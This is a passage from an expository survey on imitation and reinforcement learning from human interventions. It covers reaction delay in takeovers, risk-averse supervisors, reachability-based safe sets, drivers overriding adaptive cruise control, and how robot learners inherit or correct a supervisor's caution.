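EIL could penalise the turn by using a wider window. Suppose the supervisor's delay is equally likely to be any whole number of steps from 5 to 20. A window of 10 steps includes the mistake in 6 of the 16 cases. A window of 20 steps always includes it, along with 19 other steps.

The extra labels do little harm if the robot often takes the same actions in the same places without a takeover. EIL then has many examples in which walking along the middle of the path is good enough, and these outweigh the few that mark it as bad. The labels do more harm in places the robot rarely visits. If the robot slows down near the edge after a bad turn, it learns from a wide window that slowing down there is a mistake.

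Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps before a takeover in driving simulations. The learner did poorly when they treated every action outside the short window as good, and also when they treated every action inside the long one as bad. They concluded that the 30 steps before a takeover contain both good and bad actions. Their human experts sometimes reacted immediately and sometimes waited to see if the car recovered, so a single window width may not suit supervisors who behave this way.

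### Moving the correction back in time

Another remedy is to change the actions recorded before the takeover. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the supervisor's decision at step *t* depends on how dangerous the situation was at step *t* − *k*\*, where *k*\* is an unknown reaction delay. Its *backtracking* algorithm keeps the last M states and actions in memory. When the supervisor takes over, the algorithm replaces the stored actions with a gradual transition from the learner's action M steps earlier to the supervisor's first action.

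For example, let M be 15 and let positive numbers mean steering away from the edge. The robot steered 0 at step 6 and −0.3 at the turn at step 11, and the supervisor steers +0.6 at step 21. If the transition is a straight line, the new label for step 11 is +0.2. The ideal label would be 0, because the robot only had to keep walking straight, but +0.2 is better than −0.3.

M has to be large enough to reach back to a good action. With M = 8, the transition would begin at step 13, when the robot was already heading for the edge, and the turn itself would not be corrected. The algorithm therefore doesn't need the exact delay, but someone has to choose an upper limit for it.

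Bi and colleagues train the learner to predict both what to do now and where it should be a little later. A top-level policy predicts a *sub-goal*, a compact description of the state *k* steps ahead, and a bottom-level policy chooses the action that leads there. The data contain no labels for sub-goals, so the algorithm treats the state the vehicle actually reached *k* steps later as the target. It trains the predicted sub-goal to be more similar to that state than to a randomly chosen one.

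This can make the label less sensitive to delay. At step 11, a sub-goal 10 steps ahead is the robot's position at step 21, right beside the edge. A sub-goal 30 steps ahead is its position at step 41, after the supervisor has brought it back to the middle of the path. The robot would have been in much the same place at step 41 if the supervisor had taken over promptly.

The longer horizon makes the bottom-level policy's task harder, because many actions can lead to the same place in three seconds. Bi and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and varied *k* in their experiments. The method also assumes that the supervisor can undo the mistake. If the robot falls before the supervisor reacts, its later position is a poor sub-goal however large *k* is.

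They tested the approach in a city-driving simulator and on a remote-controlled truck, and report that it trained faster and reached better final performance than ordinary learning from demonstrations. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of correcting for delay, because the two methods also use different data and policy structures.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a system that controls a car's speed. When a driver presses a pedal, the algorithm extends that section of driving backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. If the driver accelerates between 100 and 140 metres along the route, the system learns to start accelerating at 80 metres. It then averages the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overcorrect.

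In a simulator study with 43 participants, drivers were more satisfied with the adaptive system than with the original and intervened less often. The study tested the system as a whole, so the stretching may have contributed little to these results. The rule also measures the wrong thing, since holding the pedal for six seconds rather than one doesn't necessarily mean the driver reacted later.

### Leaving out the first moments of control

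Slow reactions can also affect the start of the correction. People may hesitate after taking over or move the controls abruptly while they get used to them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards data from the beginning of each intervention.

They trained a shared policy on up to 96 robots, starting with human demonstrations and a version of HG-DAgger. The policy outputs 30 actions at a time, or about one second of movement. A training example must normally contain 30 consecutive human actions, and the algorithm skips a set number of possible starting points after each takeover. A 60-step intervention has 31 possible starting points, so skipping the first 15 leaves 16.

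The filter removes clumsy actions, but it also removes the supervisor's response at the most dangerous moment. If a robot is about to step off the ledge, the half second after the takeover may contain the only example of how to save it. The filter can also remove very short corrections entirely. The study's main results come from a later stage, in which robots learn from their own successful runs, so those results are not evidence that the filter helps.

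That later stage also allows for delay. When a run fails, the algorithm takes about three seconds of the robot's experience, ending a third of a second before the recorded failure in case the operator recorded it late. It searches successful runs for similar moments, and the policy then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments. The algorithm doesn't have to identify which step caused the failure, but it does need successful runs that included similar situations.

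### Asking how late the takeover was

A supervisor may know that they stepped in late, even if they couldn't say by how many steps. Zhu and colleagues use this knowledge in their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI). After a takeover, the supervisor gives it one of four ratings:

| Rating | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The car has made a minor mistake |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot or has missed a clear opportunity |
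| 3 | It will crash unless someone acts immediately |
| 4 | It has already crashed, or the supervisor can't prevent the crash |

In their takeover model, each of the learner's actions has a cost, and the supervisor steps in when the total over the last *w* steps exceeds a threshold α. They treat the supervisor's rating as α. A distracted supervisor has a high α because they let more errors accumulate before acting. The model is close to Teegavarapu and colleagues' progress rule, which in simple cases also adds up the value gaps of the last few steps.

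The ratings let the algorithm compare short segments of driving. Suppose a supervisor interrupted segment A at α = 3 and left segment B alone at α = 2. Under the model, A's cost was above 3 and B's was at most 2, so A was worse. If the supervisor had left B alone at α = 4, its cost could have been anything up to 4, so the algorithm would ignore the pair.

LfDI trains a cost function *c*(*s*, *a*) to agree with these comparisons. It calculates the probability that A is worse as

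P(A worse than B) = exp(C_A) / (exp(C_A) + exp(C_B)),

where C_A and C_B are the total costs of the two segments. If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88.

The comparison can reveal a mistake even when its timing is unknown. Suppose A consists of the robot's stumble and nine ordinary steps, while B consists of ten ordinary steps. If all ordinary steps have the same cost, the totals differ by the cost of the stumble minus the cost of one ordinary step. Training can therefore increase A's total cost relative to B's only by raising the cost of the stumble relative to that of an ordinary step.

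This is the case in which RLIF learned nothing about the stumble. The comparison is less informative about the turn towards the edge, because the robot walks beside the edge only after turning towards it. The algorithm can attribute the takeover to the turn, the steps beside the edge or both.

Because comparisons alone were not enough in practice, LfDI also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to output the size of that noise, so actions further from the expert's get higher costs. LfDI trains the final policy to keep costs low in all recorded states and to copy the expert's actions where they are available.

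Human experts supervised the learner in three driving simulations. The table gives the average distance driven on the highway, in simulator units, and the share of runs completed in the other two tasks. "Ended early" means the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
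|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Comparisons of video clips | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| EIL, modified | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

LfDI had the lowest rate of early endings in all three tasks. The improvement was large on the highway, where the experts had intervened more than 2,200 times, and small at the intersection, where stuck cars often blocked the road. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part.

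EIL's result on the highway is probably not a fair test of the method. After their trials with different windows, Zhu and colleagues marked only the steps outside the 30-step window as good. They don't say whether they still marked any steps as bad. If they didn't, EIL would have had almost no information about what to avoid.

LfDI did worse when parts of it were removed. When the supervisors' ratings were replaced with the level of attention they had been asked in advance to give, the highway distance fell to 706 units and 58% of runs ended early. This is still better than HG-DAgger, and about half of the gain in distance over HG-DAgger did not depend on the supervisors' own ratings. Without the noise-based training, LfDI covered only 381 units and 99% of its runs ended early.

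The ratings describe how bad the situation had become by the time the supervisor took over, and don't measure delay directly. If another car swerves in front of the learner, an attentive supervisor may react within half a second and still choose 3 because a crash was imminent, while a distracted supervisor may miss a minor mistake for five seconds and choose 1. The model needs this information if supervisors really do add up errors, but an algorithm couldn't use it to work out how far back to look for the cause.

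### Labelling states the robot never reached

In an anticipatory takeover, the supervisor acts before the expected mistake happens, so the log doesn't contain it. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, therefore project the takeover forwards in time. Their software predicts where the robot would go if it repeated its current action for the next H steps, and shows the supervisor this path before the robot moves.

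If the supervisor takes over, the algorithm assumes that they would also prefer their own action to the learner's in each of the first L predicted states. Suppose the supervisor steers the robot away from the edge when it is 1 metre away and moving 0.1 metres closer with each step. With L = 5, the algorithm adds the same comparison for distances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 metres, although the robot never got that close.

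For each comparison, the training loss is

−ln σ(β ln π(a_h | s̃) − β ln π(a_n | s̃)),

where s̃ is a predicted state, a_h is the human's action, a_n is the learner's and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two probabilities. With β = 1, a policy that chooses the human's action 20% of the time and its own 60% of the time has a loss of 1.39. If training reverses those probabilities, the loss falls to 0.29. A second loss trains the policy to copy the supervisor's actual corrections.

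If L is too small, the comparisons don't reach the most dangerous states, but if it is too large, the supervisor's action may no longer be appropriate. For example, a driver who steers left to pass a parked car would not keep steering left after passing it. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the human. This limit grows with the number of wrong comparisons and with the difference between the states in the data and those the learner visits.

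They tested the method on driving and robot-arm tasks, with both trained networks and people as experts. They report that it reached near-optimal policies with fewer demonstrations and less monitoring than earlier methods. With human supervisors, some of the benefit may come from displaying the path, since seeing it can change when people take over. The displayed path also gives the algorithm a good estimate of what the supervisor expected, whereas MILE has to infer this from the supervisor's behaviour.

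But the displayed path assumes that the robot will repeat its current action. At step 8 it would not have shown the supervisor the turn at step 11, because the robot was still walking straight ahead. It can also show a crash that would never happen. A robot that always corrects its course half a metre from the edge appears to be heading for a fall when it is 1 metre away. If the supervisor trusts the display and takes over, the algorithm adds comparisons for a mistake the robot would not have made.

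### What an early takeover hides

The log doesn't record what the robot would have done if the supervisor had waited. Suppose the supervisor takes over 50 times at the same point beside the ledge, and the robot never falls. The supervisor may have prevented 50 falls, or the robot may have been about to step away from the edge every time. Both explanations produce the same log, so we can't use Bayes' rule to choose between them without an assumption about how accurate the supervisor's predictions are.

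Learning from these takeovers can make the error permanent. RLIF penalises the robot for approaching the point where the supervisor takes over, so the robot goes there less often and has fewer chances to show that it can recover. A takeover rate that falls to zero would look like progress, even if the takeovers only reflected the supervisor's caution.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' experts saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see if it would recover. Waiting lets the log record any recovery, which shows that the mistake was recoverable. But if the car doesn't recover, the supervisor may take over too late to prevent a crash, and the algorithm has a longer stretch of driving to search for the cause.

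Unnecessary takeovers can also keep the learner from seeing the rest of the task. In Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, an emergency stop ended the run. When random stops interrupted about 90% of otherwise successful runs, RIFT's success rate fell from 99% to 91%, and when they interrupted 99% of those runs, it fell to 61%. Missed stops did much less harm. The success rate was still 95% when the supervisor failed to press the button on 99% of the steps where they should have.

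A system can collect some of the missing evidence by asking the supervisor before it hands over control. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020), software halts the robot when it predicts a failure and asks the supervisor if they agree. If they do, they take over; otherwise the robot carries on, and the rest of the run shows whether the supervisor was right. This works only for tasks where the robot can safely stop and wait.

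The software collects one-sided evidence, because the robot never continues when the supervisor predicts a failure. The supervisor can also stop the robot without being asked. Ablett and colleagues treat such a stop as a failure that the software missed, and make the software quicker to predict failures in future. A supervisor who steps in too early would therefore make the software halt the robot more often, without any evidence that the robot would have failed.

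In simulation, researchers could test both kinds of prediction by replaying the run without the takeover. When the supervisor takes over, the software would save the simulation's complete state, including the learner's memory and the movements of other vehicles. The supervisor would continue as usual. Later, the software would restore that state many times and let the learner carry on alone, with different random events each time.

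The share of replays that end in a fall estimates the risk at the moment of the takeover. A few replays are not enough to show that the risk is small. If the robot doesn't fall in 20 replays, the true chance of a fall could still be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence limit. This limit drops below 8% after 36 replays without a fall, and to 3% after about 100.

The replays also need to use the policy the learner had at the time, since a later version might recover where the earlier one would have fallen. They can reveal only the risks the simulator includes. If the supervisor took over because they saw loose gravel, replays on a smooth simulated path would wrongly suggest there was no reason to take over.

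Researchers could record a physical robot running unsupervised in a place where failures do no damage, then ask people to mark when they would have taken over. The recording would show what happened after each mark. People may behave differently when no real robot is at risk, but the method could at least identify situations where they expect failures that rarely happen.

Unsupervised runs can also improve the training data directly. Zhu and colleagues added such runs to LfDI's highway data and gave every crash a rating of 4. This reduced the share of test runs that ended early from 50% to 34%.

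A takeover can be reasonable even if it turns out that nothing would have gone wrong without it. If the robot has a 10% chance of falling, on average nine out of ten replays without the takeover will end safely. Whether the supervisor was right to step in depends on the size of the risk and on how much they are willing to give up to avoid it.

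## Risk-averse supervisors and the caution learners inherit

Two supervisors who agree that a robot has a 5% chance of falling may still disagree about whether to take over, because one of them minds a fall more. Supervisors may also disagree about the chance itself. Either way, the more cautious one steps in earlier, and a learner trained on those takeovers tends to become cautious too. Whether the learner's caution is a fault depends on why the supervisor was cautious.

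### Four reasons to step in early

At the fork, a risk-neutral supervisor with a threshold of 2 takes over when the value gap, 100*p* − 6, is greater than 2, which means *p* is above 0.08. A supervisor with the same threshold who gives a fall twice as much weight has a value gap of 200*p* − 6 and takes over when *p* is above 0.04.

One reason for the extra weight is that people often mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. This is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. In a simplified form, the value of an outcome is

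v(x) = x for a gain, and v(x) = λx for a loss,

where *x* is the difference from a reference point and λ is greater than 1. Suppose the supervisor regards the long route's −16 as normal. The short route then offers a gain of 6 points if the robot stays upright and a loss of 94 if it falls. With λ = 2, the gap is 2 × 94p − 6(1 − p) = 194p − 6, and takeovers begin at p = 0.041. But if the reference point is zero, every outcome on both routes is a loss. The whole gap doubles to 200p − 12, and takeovers begin at 0.07. Loss aversion therefore has much less effect if the supervisor sees lost time as a loss too.

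Another reason is that people may give small probabilities too much weight. Prospect theory replaces *p* with a decision weight, often written as

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g),

where *g* is below 1. With g = 0.69, a 3% chance counts as about 8%, so takeovers begin at about p = 0.03. A 50% chance counts as only 45%, so this supervisor is cautious about small risks but not about large ones.

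Engineers often use a different formula for concern about bad outcomes. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share *q* of outcomes. On the short route the worst outcomes are the falls, so as long as *p* is no larger than *q*,

CVaR = −(10 + 100p/q).

For example, let q = 0.5 and p = 0.04. Out of 100 runs, the supervisor considers only the worst 50, which include all 4 falls and have an average value of −18. The long route is always worth −16, so the gap is 2, just as it is when a fall counts double. A supervisor who considers only the worst 5% of outcomes would start to take over at p = 0.004.

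The remaining two reasons don't require a special attitude to risk. A supervisor may overestimate the hazard, with a belief p̂ higher than *p*. Or a fall may actually be worse than the designers assumed, so that the correct gap is cp − 6 with *c* above 100.

| Supervisor | Value gap | Takeovers begin at p = |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100p − 6 | 0.08 |
| Gives a fall double weight | 200p − 6 | 0.04 |
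| Overweights small probabilities, g = 0.69 | 100w(p) − 6 | 0.03 |
| Considers only the worst half of outcomes | 200p − 6 | 0.04 |
| Believes a fall is twice as likely as it is | 100 × 2p − 6 | 0.04 |
| Knows that a fall costs 200 points | 200p − 6 | 0.04 |

The robot can't tell the four supervisors who start at 0.04 apart by their takeovers at this fork, but what it should learn depends on which one it has. Suppose *p* is 0.05. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, the short route is worth −15, and a robot that avoids it to prevent takeovers loses 1 point per run. If the penalty is 200 points, the short route is worth −20, and avoiding it saves 4 points per run.

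### States from which a fall is still avoidable

A supervisor beside the ledge must judge whether the robot can still stop in time, which is more urgent than comparing two routes. *Reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory, can be used to check this by calculating the states from which a system can avoid failure.

The calculation starts with a function h(s) that is negative when the system has failed. At the ledge, it could be the robot's distance from the edge, which becomes negative once the robot has gone over. As *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines it, the value of a state is the smallest *h* the system will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure:

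V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state. This V measures the closest approach to failure, unlike the value functions in earlier sections, which add up rewards. The states with V(s) < 0 form the *unsafe set*. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes them as the states from which the robot is doomed to fail despite its best efforts.

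Suppose the robot is walking towards the edge at 0.3 metres per step, and each step of braking reduces its speed by 0.1 metres per step. Once it starts to brake, it moves 0.2 metres, then 0.1, then stops. If it starts to brake 0.5 metres from the edge, it stops with 0.2 metres to spare, so V is 0.2. If it starts at 0.2 metres, it ends up 0.1 metres over the edge, so V is −0.1 and the state is unsafe even though the robot is still on the path.

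A supervisor has to judge this without knowing exactly how the robot brakes. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) assume that the supervisor does a similar calculation using imagined dynamics, f_S, to get a value V_S. The supervisor takes over when V_S falls to a margin μ, plus or minus some random error. The *supervisor safe set* contains the states in which V_S is at least μ. If *h* is the distance from an obstacle, a margin of μ has the same effect as imagining that the obstacle extends μ further in every direction.

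### Working out what the supervisor imagines

To find f_S, McPherson and colleagues compute V_S for a range of possible dynamics and check which dynamics best explain the takeovers. If the supervisor uses a particular f_S, they should always take over at about the same value of V_S, whatever the robot is doing.

In the ledge example, a supervisor has taken over three times at different speeds. One candidate is the robot's true braking, and the other is weaker braking that reduces the speed by only 0.05 metres per step each time. The last two columns show how far from the edge the robot would stop under each.

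| Speed (metres per step) | Distance from edge at takeover | Room left, true braking | Room left, weaker braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.2 | 0.40 m | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.3 | 0.85 m | 0.55 m | 0.10 m |

The weaker braking fits the takeovers perfectly with a margin of 0.10 metres, so the algorithm would infer that this supervisor underestimates the brakes and wants that margin. However, a supervisor who knew exactly how the robot brakes but wanted more room at higher speeds would take over in the same places.

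For each candidate, the algorithm sets μ and σ² to the mean and variance of V_S at the takeovers. It then picks the candidate that makes these values most probable under a normal distribution, which in practice is the one whose values vary least. Because the probabilities apply to the values and not to the robot's positions, a candidate that gives nearly the same value to every state will fit well even if it is wrong. McPherson and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a margin of at least zero and assuming that supervisors never overestimate the robot's agility.

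### Robots that keep inside the supervisor's safe set

McPherson and colleagues wanted robots to use the fitted safe set themselves. A robot that waits until the last moment to turn may alarm a supervisor who doesn't know it can still turn in time. If it turns earlier, at the edge of the supervisor's safe set, the supervisor has no reason to step in.

The experiment had 12 participants aged 18 to 29, and the analysis covered 11 of them. Each participant drove a simulated vehicle for a minute to learn how it moved, then watched vehicles head towards an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The algorithm used these choices to estimate each person's safety margin and the maximum turning rate they imagined the vehicle had. For one participant, the best-fitting maximum was three-quarters of the true one.

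In the final task, participants supervised teams of vehicles crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A vehicle had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle. If it seemed to have missed one, the participant could remove the obstacle, which cost half as many points as a crash. An unnecessary removal was one in which all nearby vehicles had already detected the obstacle. The teams differed in when they turned away:

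| Safe set used by the vehicles | How it was calculated | Unnecessary removals per trial | Share of the standard figure | Share predicted from earlier takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | True dynamics and obstacle size | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | Participant's fitted set | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Conservative | True dynamics, obstacle twice as large | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

Both alternatives led to significantly fewer unnecessary removals than the standard set. The predictions came from the earlier part of the experiment, where 397 of 440 interventions happened while the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle. Intervening that early isn't evidence of excessive fear, since nobody should wait until the last possible moment. A risk-neutral participant would also have removed some obstacles unnecessarily, because removal was worthwhile whenever a crash was at least 50% likely.

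The results support having vehicles turn earlier when a person is watching, but they are weaker evidence for fitting a set to each person. The conservative set needed no data on the participant and did at least as well as the learned set, though the difference was not significant. For nine of the 11 participants, the learned set allowed shorter detours than the conservative one, yet participants did not clearly prefer it. The learned set also did not significantly increase trust compared with the standard set.

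McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose fitted safe set included unsafe states, so the experiment provides no evidence about overconfident supervisors. A robot that adopted an overconfident supervisor's safe set would turn too late.

Later work on reachability has mostly gone in other directions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance*, a domain expert specifies what counts as failure, and software calculates the unsafe set from that. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* explains that reinforcement learning can now approximate this calculation for systems with many more variables than position and heading. These methods could make supervisor safe sets practical for more complicated robots, but someone would still have to fit the dynamics the supervisor imagines.

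### Drivers who find the machine too timid

People sometimes take over because a machine is too careful. The safe-set model doesn't cover these takeovers, because it has a single boundary and takeovers happen on the dangerous side. *Resuming manual control or not?* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017) studied 23 BMW employees driving on a motorway near Munich at rush hour with adaptive cruise control, which maintains a chosen speed and a minimum gap to the car ahead. Excluding lane changes, the drivers switched the system off 55 times and overrode it with the accelerator 106 times, so nearly two-thirds of these takeovers were attempts to go faster.

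Almost half of the accelerator presses came within seven seconds of switching the system on, and three-quarters came while the car was slowing down. Drivers were 2.8 times as likely to press the accelerator after another car had cut in. They were more likely to switch the system off when approaching a slower car or leaving the motorway, and 5.9 times as likely to do so when a single car was going to cut in within the next three seconds.

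Varotto and colleagues interpret the last result as anticipation. Their model uses the cut-ins that actually followed, so it assumes that drivers foresee them perfectly. But braking also opens a gap that may let the other car in, so braking may cause some of the cut-ins.

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations*, explain takeovers in both directions with one quantity, R, that combines felt risk and the difficulty of the driving task. Each driver has a lowest acceptable level L and a highest acceptable level H:

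- if R > H, the driver switches the system off or lowers its target speed;
- if R is between L and H, the driver leaves it alone;
- if R < L, the driver presses the accelerator or raises the target speed.

R is higher when the gap to the car ahead is short, when the driver's car is approaching that car quickly, and when other cars are about to cut in. In the fitted model, one car about to cut in raises R as much as approaching the car ahead 15 km/h faster. A random term accounts for factors the sensors don't measure. *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations*, which develops the same approach, bases the acceptable range on Risk Allostasis Theory and lets both limits vary between drivers and over time.

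Drivers who described themselves as patient and careful accepted a narrower range of risk, not just a lower maximum. In the earlier analysis, drivers who switched the system off more often also pressed the accelerator more often (a correlation of 0.905). Some drivers apparently wanted the car to drive just as they would, and took over whenever it was too bold or too timid for them. If so, counting takeovers is a poor way to measure risk aversion.

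Drivers' behaviour after taking over fits this account. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, found that speed fell after drivers switched the system off and rose after they overrode it. But none of these models measures felt risk directly. They infer R from the decisions it is supposed to explain, so a driver who presses the accelerator because they are late for work will appear to feel too little risk.

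Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, test a related idea on data from many more drivers. They measure urgency by *looming*, the closing speed divided by the distance to the car ahead. If a car is 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, looming is 0.1 per second. They fitted a model of how people brake after taking over, then used it to simulate what a human driver would have done during the previous second of assisted driving. Finally, they calculated how far actual looming exceeded the simulated level.

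For each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher. This suggests that people take over when the car drives more boldly than a human would, as expected if there is an upper limit on the risk they are willing to feel. But adding excess looming to a model that already included looming improved prediction only slightly. The model's probability of ranking a moment before a takeover above an ordinary moment rose from 0.756 to 0.765.

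### How a policy becomes overcautious

A learner can become too cautious if it never experiences efficient behaviour that looks dangerous. If the true value of *p* is 0.02, the short route is worth −12 and the long one −16. A supervisor who believes *p* is 0.1 will nearly always take over on the short route, so the robot learns to use the long route and loses 4 points per run. As with other early takeovers, the log contains no evidence that the supervisor was wrong.

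The slow learning under Spencer and colleagues' strictest expert is some evidence for this effect. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* makes a similar argument about conservative teachers. If the teacher takes over whenever the student's action is unlike their own, the student can't explore better actions that the teacher would never choose. A takeover rule based on long-term value avoids this by letting the student continue when its action is good enough, even if the teacher would have acted differently. This works only if the value estimate isn't itself too pessimistic.

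A supervisor can also make exploration safer. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) argues that a learner can enter riskier states when a person is ready to rescue it, and that automatic safety limits might keep it out of them. Four participants trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. After 20 training runs, drones trained on demonstrations followed by interventions landed successfully 90% of the time and needed 38% less human data than drones trained on demonstrations alone, which landed successfully 76% of the time. The benefit depends on the supervisor waiting long enough for the drone to reach an unfamiliar state, but Goecks and colleagues didn't measure how cautious the participants were.

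A learner that copies emergency manoeuvres can also become overcautious. In Wang and Zhou's data, the most dangerous moment often came after the takeover. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In cases that reviewers labelled as rapid closing, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and 17% of drivers braked harder than 5 m/s².

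Hard braking was probably right in many of those situations, and copying it there is reasonable. But a learner also needs examples of gentler braking. At 25 metres per second, Wang and Zhou's fitted model brakes at about 1.5 m/s² when the car ahead is 50 metres away and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, and at about 6.8 m/s² when the car ahead is 25 metres away and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. A learner trained only on cases like the second might brake several times too hard in the first. Spencer and colleagues' HG-DAgger car had the same problem with steering, which made it swerve.

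Penalties can also spread from dangerous states to safe ones nearby. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar states, which normally helps it learn from limited data. Suppose the supervisor always takes over when the robot is within 0.3 metres of an edge and never when it is further away. If the network's estimate at each position is effectively an average over everything within 0.2 metres, it predicts a quarter of the full penalty at 0.4 metres from the edge, where the supervisor never takes over. On a path 1 metre wide with a drop on each side, it predicts no penalty only on the exact centre line.

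Even a perfect learner will keep some distance from the places where people take over. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action that doesn't immediately cause a takeover can still be unacceptable to a takeover-avoiding learner, because it may lead to states where a takeover is unavoidable. This is reachability analysis with takeovers, rather than falls, as the outcome to avoid. If the supervisor takes over whenever the robot is less than 0.85 metres from an edge, a robot walking towards the edge at 0.3 metres per step has to start braking at 1.15 metres, so it adds its own stopping distance to whatever safety margin the supervisor has already included.

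The clearest example of an overcautious policy comes from Pronovost and colleagues' experiments with a simulated lunar lander. Their simulated supervisor pressed an emergency stop only if the craft descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF, which learns only to avoid takeovers, produced a lander that stayed away from the ground, because the training signal penalized landings that went slightly wrong and gave no reward for successful ones.

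This supervisor stopped the lander only in dangerous conditions, as many people would, and had no irrational fears. The learner could tell from these takeovers what a bad landing looked like, but not that the craft was supposed to land. A learner can therefore become much more cautious than its supervisor.

### Correcting the caution

RIFT did learn to land in the same experiment. It maximises

E[Σ γ^t (−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω D(s_t))],

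where φ is the probability of a takeover, D measures how far the learner's action probabilities have moved from those of its starting policy, and ω sets how much that matters. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Suppose the starting policy descends with probability 0.9 at a certain height and hovers with probability 0.1. A learner that always hovers there has D = ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, while one that always descends has D = ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1. With ω = 0.01 and no discounting, hovering for 100 steps costs 2.3 points, more than two takeovers.

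The starting policy thus preserves the purpose of the task, while the takeovers remove the policy's dangerous parts. But if the starting policy came from an overcautious person's demonstrations, RIFT would tend to preserve that caution too.

A learner can also treat corrections as suggestions. In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues use human interventions to guide exploration, but the final policy doesn't have to copy them. In states where humans had made corrections, the policy chose different actions with higher estimated values. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from human caution, because some corrections were clumsy.

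*Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for estimating a supervisor's caution explicitly. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, usually assuming that the person cares only about the average outcome. The risk-sensitive version also estimates the person's attitude to risk, expressed for example as the *q* in CVaR. At the ledge, an algorithm given the 100-point penalty for a fall and a record of takeovers beginning at *p* = 0.04 could infer that the supervisor considers only the worst half of outcomes. It could then train a risk-neutral robot that uses the short route whenever *p* is below 0.06.

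That correction depends on the figure of 100 points being accurate. Suppose *p* is 0.05 and the penalty for a fall could be either 100 points or 200. Ignoring the supervisor's caution gains 1 point per run on average if the penalty is 100 and loses 4 if it is 200, so it is worthwhile only if the algorithm assigns a probability of at least 80% to the lower figure.

The supervisor may also have good reasons for caution that a designer's reward leaves out. They may have to explain an accident to someone's family, or they may know that one bad fall would end the project. They may even choose deliberately to consider only the worst outcomes, particularly if the robot can't be replaced. If the supervisor would still choose the long route after seeing the true probabilities and consequences, a robot that takes the short one has failed to learn what they want.

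A learner has less reason to adopt caution that rests on a mistaken belief about the robot, because the supervisor would presumably abandon it if they knew better. Accommodating that caution for a while can still be worthwhile. McPherson and colleagues' vehicles took longer detours than they needed to, but this reduced unnecessary interventions, which matters when one person supervises many machines.

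People don't always want more caution, as drivers in Munich showed when they overrode their cruise control by pressing the accelerator. An algorithm that treated every takeover as a sign of danger would make such a cruise control even more timid, and drivers would presumably override it more often. Pressing the accelerator shows that the machine was too cautious, but a supervisor who has only an emergency stop can't give a robot that correction.

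## Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

People who supervise the same machine for weeks form an opinion of how far they can rely on it, which affects when they take over. Human-factors researchers have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with simulated industrial plants. Their main proposal is that people leave a task to automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the task by hand, and take over when they trust themselves more.

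Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude in which the supervisor expects the machine to help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust can be measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the machine in control, and it is all that a takeover log records.

### The pasteurisation plant

The psychologist Bonnie Muir based her account of trust in machines on theories of trust between people. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, summarise it as three expectations: that the machine will behave consistently, do its job competently, and carry out its responsibilities when people depend on it. Someone who trusts an automatic pump, for example, expects it to work tomorrow as it did today, deliver the flow they asked for, and not stop when nobody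 is watching.

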